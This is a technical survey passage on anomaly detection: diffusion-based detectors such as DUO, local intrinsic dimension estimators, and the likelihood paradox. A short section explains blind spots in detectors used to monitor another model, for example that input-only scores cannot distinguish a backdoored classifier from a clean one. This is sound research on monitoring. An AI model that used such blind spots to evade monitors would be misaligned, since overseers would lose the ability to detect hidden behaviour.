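The sensitivity score alone averages 0.856, only 0.018 above EigenScore. Adding reconstruction error raises the average by another 0.041, so about two thirds of DUO's lead over EigenScore comes from combining the two scores. They complement each other much as in the two-sheet example. Sensitivity works very well on house numbers, where reconstruction error is inverted or weak. When SVHN is the familiar dataset, sensitivity is weaker but reconstruction error is almost perfect.

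The near-OOD tests pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and add Tiny ImageNet as an anomaly for both. DUO averages an AUROC of 0.835 on these tests and EigenScore averages 0.794, with DUO's advantage coming almost entirely from Tiny ImageNet. With 500 images of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC in this range is between 0.01 and 0.02, so the two methods are indistinguishable when one CIFAR dataset is tested against the other. DiffPath does better than either method on Tiny ImageNet, scoring 0.993 and 0.995, but is close to chance between the CIFAR datasets.

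The weakest result is 0.544 for CIFAR-100 against CelebA. Sensitivity is at chance on this pairing, and reconstruction error alone would have reached 0.697. But rotating and flipping CIFAR-100 images had raised sensitivity much more than it raised reconstruction error, so DUO gave reconstruction error a weight of only 0.32. DiffPath and SCOPED scored 0.887 and 0.821, so a diffusion model can distinguish these images. When Javid and colleagues used other CelebA images to select DUO's layer and noise levels, its score rose to 0.769. Because this variant was tuned on the kind of anomaly in the test, its score shows how much the poor choice of settings lowered the original result, not what a user could expect.

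DUO is also much faster than EigenScore. It takes 0.28 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor, while EigenScore takes 9.48 seconds and 7,000 runs of the network. On larger pictures of human faces, with animal faces and microscope images as anomalies, DUO averaged 0.999. The next best method, *GEPC* (2026), averaged 0.826. GEPC checks whether a diffusion model responds consistently when an image is flipped, rotated or shifted.

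### Implications for another model's computation

These results concern the diffusion model's response to an image, so a classifier being monitored on the same image has no effect on the score. If two classifiers are identical except that one contains a backdoor, an image has the same DUO score whichever one receives it. A checkerboard trigger might raise the score because it looks unusual, but it would raise it just as much for the classifier without the backdoor. DUO may also flag a cartoon dog that a classifier trained on photographs handles in its usual way.

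A detector can take the second model into account by including that model's output. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2026) uses a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and another model's prediction, for applications such as weather forecasting and fluid dynamics. Such a detector can react when a model gives an unusual answer to an ordinary input, but it would miss an unusual mechanism that produces the usual answer.

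Denoisers can also learn from records of another system's behaviour. Barkley and colleagues recorded the movements of simulated robots whose control networks had trained on the same task from different random starting points. SCOPED separated the records perfectly on both tasks they tried. DUO was close to chance at distinguishing the behaviour of a half-trained controller from a record of its whole training, which contained similar behaviour. Both tests concern differences in behaviour, and a detector of this kind could not detect a controller that produced the same movements by a different computation.

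A more direct approach, which none of these experiments used, would be to train a denoiser on the second model's activations. Large eigenvalues would then mean that an activation vector lies between familiar groups, which could be a sign of unusual processing. Miyasawa's identity doesn't apply to the second model's own Jacobian, because it requires a network that learned to remove Gaussian noise. So high sensitivity in a classifier or language model doesn't necessarily mean that the model is uncertain.

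A simpler example from Javid and colleagues does apply to any network. In it, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between 2 and 2.5, and a feature equals the input x on the first interval and 2(x − 2) on the second. The feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, so no detector that uses only this activation can beat chance. But the slope is 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, which separates them perfectly. So in principle, a Jacobian can reveal a difference that is absent from the activations. The experiments don't compare DUO with a detector based on the activations of the same layer, so they don't show how much the Jacobian adds on real images.

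## Estimating local intrinsic dimension from neighbouring points

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point x depends on how fast F(r), the probability that a sample falls within distance r of x, grows when r is very small. F is unknown in practice, so a detector that doesn't use a generative model has to estimate this growth rate from the distances between x and its nearest neighbours in a finite set of reference representations. Simple formulas for doing this work well on clean, low-dimensional data, but in neural networks they often measure something other than dimension.

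### The maximum-likelihood estimator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) introduced the estimator that most later work builds on. If the data fill m dimensions evenly near x, the expected number of neighbours within distance t of x is proportional to t^m. Levina and Bickel model the neighbours as a Poisson process, in which points fall independently and the count in any region varies randomly around its expected value.

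Let T_j be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and take the distance to the k-th neighbour, T_k, as given. Each of the k − 1 closer neighbours then has a probability of (t/T_k)^m of being within t of x. The ratios u_j = T_j/T_k therefore behave like independent draws with density m·u^(m−1), and the log-likelihood of m is

ℓ(m) = (k − 1) log m + (m − 1) Σ log u_j,

where the sum runs over the k − 1 closer neighbours. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate

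m̂ = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k/T_j).

The estimate is 1 divided by the average log ratio. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th. The ratios are then close to 1 and their logarithms are small, so the estimate is large.

Under these assumptions, each log ratio has an exponential distribution with mean 1/m, so the errors are easy to calculate. On average, m̂ is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), and replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the formula removes this bias. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of m/√(k − 3), which is 24% of the true value with 20 neighbours and 71% with five.

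### A worked example

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a representation are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Dividing 1.6 by each of the other four distances and taking logarithms gives 0.470, 0.288, 0.134 and 0.065. These add up to 0.956, so the estimate is 4/0.956, or about 4.2. The version with k − 2 in the numerator instead of k − 1 gives about 3.1.

Adding 1 to every distance leaves the gaps between the neighbours the same but shrinks the logarithms to 0.262, 0.167, 0.080 and 0.039. They add up to 0.549, and the estimate rises to about 7.3 (or 5.5 with k − 2). It rises because the neighbours are now further away compared with the gaps between them, which is not evidence that the data fill more dimensions than before.

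### TwoNN and Gride

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use only the two nearest neighbours. Their estimator, TwoNN, is the case k = 2. A single point then supplies a single log ratio, which is far too noisy to use alone, so TwoNN pools the ratios μ = T₂/T₁ from many points and assumes that all these points share one dimension d. The proportion of ratios no larger than μ should be

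P(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), so that −log(1 − P(μ)) = d log μ.

Plotting the left side of the second equation against log μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. According to *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles*, Facco and colleagues suggest discarding the largest ratios before fitting the line. TwoNN needs constant density only as far as the second neighbour, so curved surfaces and uneven density affect it less than they affect methods that use larger neighbourhoods.

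Gride, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator of Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), compares more distant neighbours, usually the k-th and the 2k-th. In the worked example, the number of neighbours doubles from two to four as the distance grows from 1.2 to 1.5, a factor of 1.25. If the count grows like r^d, then 1.25^d is about 2 and d is about 3.1. The full method uses the distribution of the ratio μ between the distances to neighbours n₂ and n₁, which *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives as

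f(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / (μ^((n₂−1)d+1) · B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)),

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, this is TwoNN's distribution. For more distant neighbours no formula gives the most likely d, so a computer has to search for it. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that the distributions for different dimensions overlap less as k grows, so each ratio carries more information. The price, as Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) point out, is that the density must be roughly constant over a larger region.

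*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) introduces a newer estimator, L2N2, which averages the negative logarithm of the log ratio over all points. The log ratio is a random quantity divided by d, so its negative logarithm contains log d as a separate term. The average therefore increases linearly with log d, and a tuning stage sets the slope and intercept.

TwoNN, Gride and L2N2 all pool many points, but a detector needs a score for each input. The maximum-likelihood formula gives such a score directly. A local version of TwoNN pools the ratios within a group of, say, a point's 128 nearest neighbours.

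### Noise, sample size and the number of neighbours

Using more neighbours (a larger k) reduces random error but extends the neighbourhood into regions where the density may differ. In Levina and Bickel's simulations with a five-dimensional normal distribution, the estimate was much too high for the smallest values of k, close to 5 at k = 10, and increasingly too low as k grew further. The shortfall was smaller with more data and larger in higher dimensions. They chose to average the estimates for k from 10 to 20.

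With noisy data, the correct dimension depends on the scale. Levina and Bickel simulated a five-dimensional cloud that was almost a line. A sample of 100 points looked like a line, but 2,000 points filled out the space around it, and the estimate rose. More data can therefore worsen an estimate of the line's dimension, because the nearest neighbours become so close that noise determines where they are.

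Facco and colleagues deal with noise by estimating the dimension on random subsamples of different sizes. Smaller subsamples have larger gaps between points, and if the estimate stays constant over a range of sizes, this suggests that noise is not affecting it there. Denti and colleagues object that discarding data adds a lot of random error at large scales. Gride avoids this by keeping all the points and increasing k. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), for example, looks for a range of k over which the estimate stays constant in each model it examines, and chooses k from that range. Di Noia and colleagues instead choose a separate neighbourhood size for each point.

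Larger samples help most in low dimensions. In m dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbours takes about 2^m times as many points, which is 32 times as many in five dimensions and about 1,000 times in ten.

During training, a network processes examples in mini-batches and its representations keep changing, so researchers often search for neighbours only within the current batch. In a batch of 100 examples, the 20 nearest neighbours make up a fifth of the batch and are hardly a local neighbourhood. Houle, Oria and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations*, warn that estimates from such small subsets usually reflect the global structure of the data. Their method stores each example's nearest-neighbour distances from earlier batches and discards old ones when the representations have drifted. A detector for a finished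 model can avoid the problem by computing the trusted set's representations once and searching all of them.

### The distance measure

The estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by a constant doesn't change it. Squaring the distances doubles every log ratio, which halves the estimate. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is half the squared Euclidean distance, so switching from Euclidean to cosine distance halves the estimated dimension of the same data.

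A distance with a maximum value can also distort the estimate. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* applies TwoNN to a distance between proteins that can't exceed 1. The TwoNN plot should have been a straight line but was curved, and the researchers traced the curvature to this limit. They restricted the analysis to small neighbourhoods, where the limit has little influence. The same plot is an easy check for other kinds of data. Removing duplicates is another precaution, since a neighbour at distance zero makes the log ratio infinite.

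### Which points serve as neighbours

The choice of reference points can reverse which of two groups has the higher estimated dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut Wikipedia passages off at chosen words and applied Gride to the last-token representations in Qwen3-8B. At nearly every layer, passages ending in nouns had a much higher estimated dimension than passages ending in prepositions. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher estimates.

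The number of passages per word explains much of this. Representations of the same word mostly cluster together, even in different contexts. Suppose 10,000 passages are split evenly among n different final words, giving 10,000/n passages per word. If the neighbourhood size k is smaller than 10,000/n, all the neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's representation varies with context. If k is at least twice 10,000/n, both of the distances that Gride compares reach other words, and the estimate describes how the model arranges its vocabulary. With k = 128, the change should begin at about 78 different words.

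Osman and colleagues found the change where this calculation predicts it in all eight language models they tested. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave the same result on Qwen3-8B. The clusters were less clean in the last layers. Only about 20% to 40% of the nearest neighbours there shared a word in the samples with the most varied words.

A trusted set can cause the same problem in a detector. Suppose it contains 500 prompts that end in a question mark and 10 that end in a full stop. If the estimate uses 20 neighbours, a new question's neighbours can all be questions, but a new statement's neighbours must include at least 10 prompts of other kinds. The two estimates could therefore differ even if the model handles both prompts in the same way.

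### Why dimension cannot rise through the layers

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection, that the usual estimators don't track the dimension of neural representations at all. They prove that the true dimension can't rise across layers, yet studies of many networks have reported that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Researchers have often read the rise as the formation of abstract features.

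They use the pointwise dimension,

d(x) = lim log F(r) / log r as r → 0,

which is m when F(r) = c·r^m, just like LID. A function is Lipschitz if there is some constant L such that the function never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. The theorem is that if f is Lipschitz, then for almost every input x,

d(f(x)) ≤ d(x),

where the left side refers to the distribution of the outputs.

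Inputs within a small distance ρ of x have outputs within Lρ of f(x), so an output is at least as likely to land within Lρ of f(x) as an input is to land within ρ of x. If the input probability is c·ρ^d, then the output probability at radius r = Lρ is at least (c/L^d)·r^d. If the outputs had a higher dimension d′, their probability would shrink like r^d′ and fall below this minimum for small enough r, so their dimension can be at most d. A large L changes only the constant in front of r^d, which does not affect the dimension in the limit of small r.

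Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual connections and normalisation are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. The theorem does not cover operations with sudden jumps, such as sending each token to the few subnetworks with the highest scores. In the rest of the network, it applies to each layer in turn, so the dimension cannot increase.

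The estimates nevertheless rose again with TwoNN on several image classifiers and with Gride on three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B), which were given 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. They also rose within each image class analysed separately. However, these estimators can rank layers in the wrong order, because they can underestimate dimension by different factors at different layers.

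The theorem concerns vanishingly small distances, but the estimators use neighbours at whatever distances occur in the data. For example, if reference points lie about a centimetre apart in a sheet of paper 0.1 millimetres thick, the estimated dimension is close to 2, although the true dimension is 3. If a layer stretches only the thickness, by a factor of 1,000, the sheet becomes a block 10 centimetres thick and the estimate rises towards 3. A rising estimate can therefore reflect a real change in geometry even when the true dimension stays the same. In this example, the Jacobian spectrum would also show the change, as a singular value of 1,000.

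### Why the dimension of text is zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer show that the true dimension is zero at every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary, so all possible prompts of finite length can be numbered in a single list, and each produces one representation at a given layer and token position. Any representation that can occur therefore has a probability c > 0, and a ball of radius r around it contains at least that much probability, however small r is. As r shrinks, log c stays fixed while log r goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero.

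Digital images are also finite in number, but Schulte and Rügamer regard them as approximations to a continuous range of scenes. There is no similar continuous range between two tokens. The spacing between text representations can still be meaningful, but the result implies that a positive estimate for text describes their arrangement at a particular scale rather than a dimension in the strict sense.

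### What the estimates follow instead

To find out what causes the rise, Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances to the neighbours. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as the distances to the 32nd and 64th. As in the worked example, adding similar amounts to all the distances brings their ratios closer to 1, which raises the estimate.

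The researchers ruled out two other explanations. The number of coordinates can't be responsible, because it was 4,096 at every layer of the language models. The average cosine similarity between representations also changed little from layer to layer. The spread of variance across directions, however, followed the estimates closely. The researchers measured this spread by an entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank, here of the representations instead of a Jacobian. Entropy and estimated dimension both rose steeply in the early layers of the language models and fell in the later ones, and they also moved closely together in the image models. The evidence is a resemblance between curves, and the researchers leave a formal explanation to future work. But entropy has the advantage that it can rise freely, because a layer can amplify weak directions without creating new ones.

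### Tests on data of known dimension

On artificial data, where the true dimension is known, the estimates can be too high or too low. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of various dimensions and found that both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension, by an amount that grew drastically as the true dimension rose. The main reason is a shortage of nearby points. In a two-dimensional disc of radius 1, a circle that contains one of the 5,000 points on average has a radius of 0.014. The corresponding radius is 0.43 in ten dimensions and 0.92 in 100 dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours are nearly as far away as the edge of the ball.

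Levina and Bickel had already observed this bias in 2004. They tried removing points near the edge, but this helped little. They also rejected correcting the estimates with a curve from simulated data, because the bias depends on the distribution of the points as well as their dimension and number. They expected the problem to be minor in practice, since most interesting data would have few dimensions.

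Noise can instead make the estimate too high. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested TwoNN on spheres of one to eight dimensions in a 32-dimensional space, with 500 points and noise of size 0.05. TwoNN's estimates were between 2 and 18 times too high, including an estimate of 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. Adly had planned to measure the dimension of a small network's representations, but drew no conclusions from those measurements after this test.

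Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every coordinate would explain the size of the error. On a circle of radius 1, 500 random points have a nearest neighbour about 0.006 away on average. The noise separates two points by about 0.05 × √64, or 0.4, so it almost completely determines which points are neighbours. The noise fills 32 dimensions, so a larger sample would move the TwoNN estimate towards 32 rather than 1.

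Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, found that both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator can fail even without noise. They placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. As the number of points increased, TwoNN's estimate diverged to infinity, and the maximum-likelihood estimate did not settle at 1 either. Each point has one neighbour on either side at the same distance, so TwoNN's ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The maximum-likelihood formula is less affected, giving about 1.2 on a nearly straight stretch with k = 20, where the distances come in equal pairs. Both methods assume that points are sampled independently at random, which leaves irregular gaps.

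Real data are rarely so regular, but Mordacq and colleagues point out that some training methods deliberately arrange representations relative to one another, which also breaks the independence assumption. They instead estimate dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines connecting all the points. With n points in d dimensions, the tree's total length grows like n^((d−1)/d). On the helix, the length hardly changes as points are added, so the exponent is near 0 and the estimated dimension is near 1.

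### What a biased estimate means for detection

A dimension estimate can be inaccurate and still work for detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An estimator that gives 20 for every normal input and 25 for every anomalous one is a perfect detector, even if the true dimension is 50 in both groups. Mordacq and colleagues' estimates are useful even though nobody can check them against the true dimension. Across 33 pretrained image models, lower estimates from their spanning-tree method went with higher classification accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.8.

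But if the bias causes the separation, the detector works for a reason other than dimension. Suppose the five neighbours in the worked example lie in a flat region that also contains x. If x moves one unit away at right angles to this region, the distances become 1.41, 1.56, 1.72, 1.80 and 1.89, and the estimate rises from 4.2 to 6.5. The reference data have not changed, and the estimate has risen because x is now isolated from them. That might be a useful warning, but it is not evidence of extra dimensions.

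A researcher who wants to attribute a result to dimension should therefore test simpler scores on the same inputs, such as the distance to the k-th neighbour or the length of the activation vector. Matching the normal and anomalous inputs by topic, length and final token would also help, as would checking that the result holds for several values of k. If the effect disappears under these controls, the detector may still detect unusual inputs well, but the dimension-based explanation is wrong.

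Random error in the estimates limits detection even when the true dimensions differ. Suppose normal inputs have a local dimension of 10, anomalous ones have 12, and all the assumptions of the maximum-likelihood estimator hold. With 20 neighbours, the AUROC is about 0.71. Using 100 neighbours raises it to about 0.90, but the density must then be constant over a much larger region.

### What the estimates have tracked in language models

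Averaging over many tokens removes most of this random error, so the estimates are more useful for monitoring a model's training than for judging a single input. *Less is More* (Ruppik et al., 2025) applied the local version of TwoNN to tokens from a language model's last layer and averaged the results. Most of its experiments sampled 60,000 tokens and used neighbourhoods of 128.

Training RoBERTa further on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues between people, lowered the estimate on held-out dialogues by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles, the original and further-trained models differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing the estimates therefore showed, without labels, which kind of text the additional training had used. If the values were normally distributed, a difference of 1.19 standard deviations would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80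 for individual tokens. But this AUROC would measure how well the estimate distinguishes two versions of a model on the same text, while an anomaly detector has to distinguish two inputs to one model.

The result also adds to the doubt about backdoors, because training on a trigger might lower the dimension estimate for inputs that contain it. Ruppik and colleagues did not test this.

Their second experiment concerned grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 197. When trained on 10% or 15% of all possible sums, it never learned to solve the others, and the estimate rose and then stayed mostly flat. With more than 20%, it eventually solved almost all of them. In these runs the estimate on the training data rose at first, then fell sharply around when accuracy on new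 sums began to improve. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in every run, so it did not distinguish the runs that grokked from those that didn't. The researchers say the estimate predicts grokking, but since the two changes coincided, the fall looks more like a sign that grokking has begun.

In a third experiment, a model learned to track what a user wants during a conversation. Validation loss reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But accuracy continued to improve and the estimated dimension continued to fall until both levelled off after roughly 25,000 batches.

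The fourth experiment concerned overfitting in an emotion classifier. The average dimension estimate fell from 9.94 to 7.25 during the first pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 over later passes. Validation loss rose sharply over the same period. However, the model was still improving on rare emotions while getting worse on common ones, so the rising estimate did not mean that further training was only harmful.

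Ruppik and colleagues' estimates depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size, and they are not comparable between different kinds of model. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the representations changed the estimates by more than 1. The researchers therefore interpret only changes within one model, measured with the same settings. Those changes were consistent across repeated training runs, but they could reflect a change in how variance is spread just as well as a change in dimension.

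The kind of text also affects the estimate. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of each text as a separate set of points and used an estimator closely related to the spanning-tree method. Average estimates were 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical writing, 8 to 9 for encyclopedia articles and news, and 9 to 10.5 for opinion and fiction. Estimates were higher for texts with a more varied vocabulary and lower for repetitive texts. After the researchers controlled for length, the estimate was essentially uncorrelated with the model's uncertainty about the next token, so it adds information to the usual measures of confidence. But a detector that used scientific abstracts as its trusted set would tend to flag short stories, even when the model was processing them normally.

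## Estimating local intrinsic dimension from a generative model

Nearest-neighbour estimators need reference points close to the input, and an unfamiliar input may have none. A generative model can help, because in learning a distribution it also learns roughly how many dimensions the distribution fills near any point. In anomaly detection, such estimates help explain a strange failure of likelihood as an anomaly score.

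### The likelihood paradox

Diffusion models can compute the probability density, or likelihood, of a given image, as can normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn random noise into images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows that flagging images with a low likelihood can be a very poor way to detect unfamiliar ones. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images about 94% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.063. A diffusion model reached 0.064. Yet neither model generates house numbers. This paradox appears only when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones. When a flow was trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 supplied the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.987.

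Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. Suppose a model of three-dimensional data puts nearly all its probability in a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and one millionth in the third. The remaining probability, 1 in 10,000, is in a distant thread, with a standard deviation of 1 along its length and one millionth in the other two directions. If both are Gaussian, the density at the centre of each is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its three standard deviations, which is about 10⁶ for the sheet and 10⁻⁴/10⁻¹² = 10⁸ for the thread. The density is therefore about a hundred times higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet, although only about one generated point in 10,000 lands on the thread.

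The sheet has LID 2 and the thread has LID 1. Each missing dimension divides the volume by the ratio of the large standard deviation to the small one, which is a million here. Images have thousands of pixel values, so even a modest ratio can have a large effect. With a ratio of 10 and 100 missing dimensions, the volume is 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller.

Kamkari and colleagues argue that house numbers lie in a region where the learned distribution has high density but low local dimension. This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If a model assigned high density to a region of higher dimension than its training data, that region would contain a lot of probability, so the model would generate images from it.

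The argument shows how the paradox is possible, but not why real house numbers lie in such a region. For flows, the researchers point to earlier findings that these networks respond mainly to local correlations between pixels, which many kinds of image share. They also tested whether the cause was a poor fit to the training data, by replacing the CIFAR-10 test images with images that the flow had generated itself, which match its learned distribution by construction. Poor fit can't be the whole explanation, because likelihood did even worse on these images, with an AUROC of 0.014 against house numbers. Adding LID raised this to 0.950.

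### A rule with two thresholds

The resulting detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its LID are high, and flags all others. LID here is the dimension of the model's learned distribution around the image, which may differ from the dimension of the dataset the image came from.

Kamkari and colleagues treat low LID as a warning sign only when the likelihood is high, whereas Ma and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to have high LID. When Kamkari and colleagues flagged images by low LID alone, the flow trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.936. With the two datasets reversed, the AUROC was 0.014, because the unfamiliar photographs had a higher LID than the familiar house numbers. LID rises when unfamiliar images are more complex than the training data and falls when they are simpler. This may explain an apparent contradiction, since *Estimating local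 intrinsic dimension via density estimation* (Tempczyk, 2025) reports that estimates from a related method called ID-NF tend to increase on out-of-distribution inputs.

### Counting the singular values of a generator

A flow is a function f that turns a Gaussian noise vector z into an image x. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of its Jacobian at z, then

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) − Σ log σ_i,

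where p_Z is the density of the noise. Near x, the generated images form a cloud whose width along each axis is proportional to one singular value. The number of singular values that are not negligible is therefore an estimate of the LID. Likelihood and LID come from the same spectrum, and very small singular values raise the first while lowering the second.

It is difficult to decide which singular values are negligible. A flow is invertible, so none of its singular values is exactly zero, and counting the nonzero ones always gives the full number of pixel values. For a Jacobian with singular values 2, 0.5, 0.001 and 0.000001, the estimated dimension is 2 with a cut-off of 0.01, 3 with a cut-off of 0.0001 and 4 with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰. The stable rank needs no cut-off, but here it is only about 1.06, because it gives little weight to the direction with singular value 0.5.

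Kamkari and colleagues set the cut-off without using anomalies. They estimate the average dimension of the training data by local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions in which a point's nearest neighbours spread out. They then adjust the cut-off until the flow's average estimate on 80 training images matches that dimension. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.730 with a fixed cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.936. For clothing against handwritten digits, it lowered the AUROC from 0.961 to 0.951.

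For diffusion models, the researchers adapt the normal bundle estimator. At low noise, a good denoiser moves a noisy image straight back towards the surface where the training images lie. The method adds noise to an image thousands of times, records the direction of each correction and stacks these vectors in a matrix. The number of singular values above the cut-off estimates how many directions lead off the surface, and subtracting this number from the number of pixel values gives the LID. The researchers acknowledge that, on images, these estimates differ greatly from those of other methods. They think their rule works anyway because it uses only the ranking of the estimates.

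Another weakness of a flow's Jacobian is that its spectrum at one image also depends on training images that are nothing like it. *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods* (Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this in one dimension. If the data follow a standard normal distribution, the function from noise to data can be the identity, with a slope of 1 everywhere. If an equally large group of points centred on 100 is added, the function has to stretch to cover both groups. Its slope at the data point 0 rises to about 1.6, although the data near 0 have hardly changed.

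### Results by dataset pair

The table gives AUROCs for likelihood alone and for the two-threshold rule. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Flow: likelihood | Flow: two thresholds | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
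| Fashion-MNIST / EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.072 | 0.933 | 0.045 | 0.945 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.370 | 0.638 | 0.340 | 0.663 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
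| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.490 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.504 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The rule largely corrects the failure on house numbers, where likelihood was almost perfectly inverted. It helps much less with faces and hardly at all when one CIFAR dataset is tested against the other. This fits the explanation, because the two CIFAR datasets contain similar photographs, and LID can't tell them apart if their complexity is the same.

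The AUROCs somewhat overstate the rule's performance. A detector with two thresholds doesn't rank images in a single order, so Kamkari and colleagues tried 500,000 pairs of thresholds and drew the curve through the best results. With a very low LID threshold, the rule becomes the ordinary likelihood detector, so it can hardly score worse than likelihood alone. The best pair also depends on the anomalies, which a user would not have in advance. In all eight cases where the researchers tested LID alone, the combined AUROC equals the higher of the two single-score AUROCs. A user who had to divide a fixed number of false alarms between the two thresholds would probably catch fewer anomalies.

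But LID did work better than another measure of how sharply peaked the density is, the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood. When the researchers replaced LID with this length, the flow's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.722 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.951 to 0.516 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

### Later comparisons

Later researchers have seldom tested the rule. Javid and colleagues compare DUO with twelve other detectors, but not with this one. Kamkari and colleagues' results, averaged over the same twelve dataset pairings, are 0.835 for flows and 0.813 for diffusion models. EigenScore averages 0.838 and DUO averages 0.897. The comparison is rough because the models and test samples differ. The diffusion version of the rule scores higher than DUO on CIFAR-100 against SVHN (0.945 to 0.839) but much lower on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (0.560 to 0.876).

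*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) includes the rule, which scores 0.945 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, while Bhuyan's own method scores 0.806. Kamkari and colleagues had already published the same 0.945 figure, so this is probably not an independent test.

Bhuyan's approach also suggests that the paradox may be largely a result of modeling pixels. The method trains diffusion models on the representations of three pretrained image networks and uses only likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the likelihood of representations from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, detected house numbers with an AUROC of about 0.98. Representations from DINOv2 separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.96, while the two-threshold rule was close to chance on that pair. On corrupted images, however, DINOv2 representations reached only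 0.57. The pretrained networks had a large advantage over the pixel models because they had learned from far more data.

Bhuyan combines the networks by converting each score into a percentile among normal images and using the lowest percentile as the final score. The same procedure could combine likelihood and LID into one score, so a user would need to choose only one threshold.

### LIDL: reading the dimension from added noise

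LIDL, which Tempczyk and others introduced in 2022, estimates dimension from how quickly the density at a point falls as noise spreads the data out, rather than by counting singular values. Tempczyk explains the idea with data in a plane. If the data fill a square, doubling a small amount of noise leaves the density in the middle unchanged, because as much probability spreads in as out. If the data lie along a line, the noise spreads them sideways, and doubling it halves the density. If the data are all at one point, doubling the noise quarters the density.

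In general, for data with N coordinates and local dimension m, adding noise with a small standard deviation σ gives

log p_σ(x) ≈ (m − N) log σ + constant.

LIDL adds noise at several levels and trains a separate density model, usually a flow, at each. It then fits a straight line to log p_σ(x) against log σ and adds N to the slope. For the single point in the plane, the slope is log(1/4)/log 2 = −2, so the estimate is 2 − 2 = 0.

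The added noise also sets the scale of the measurement, since LIDL does not count directions in which the data are much thinner than the noise. To ignore noise already in the data, Tempczyk recommends adding noise at least ten times as large.

### FLIPD: the dimension from one diffusion model

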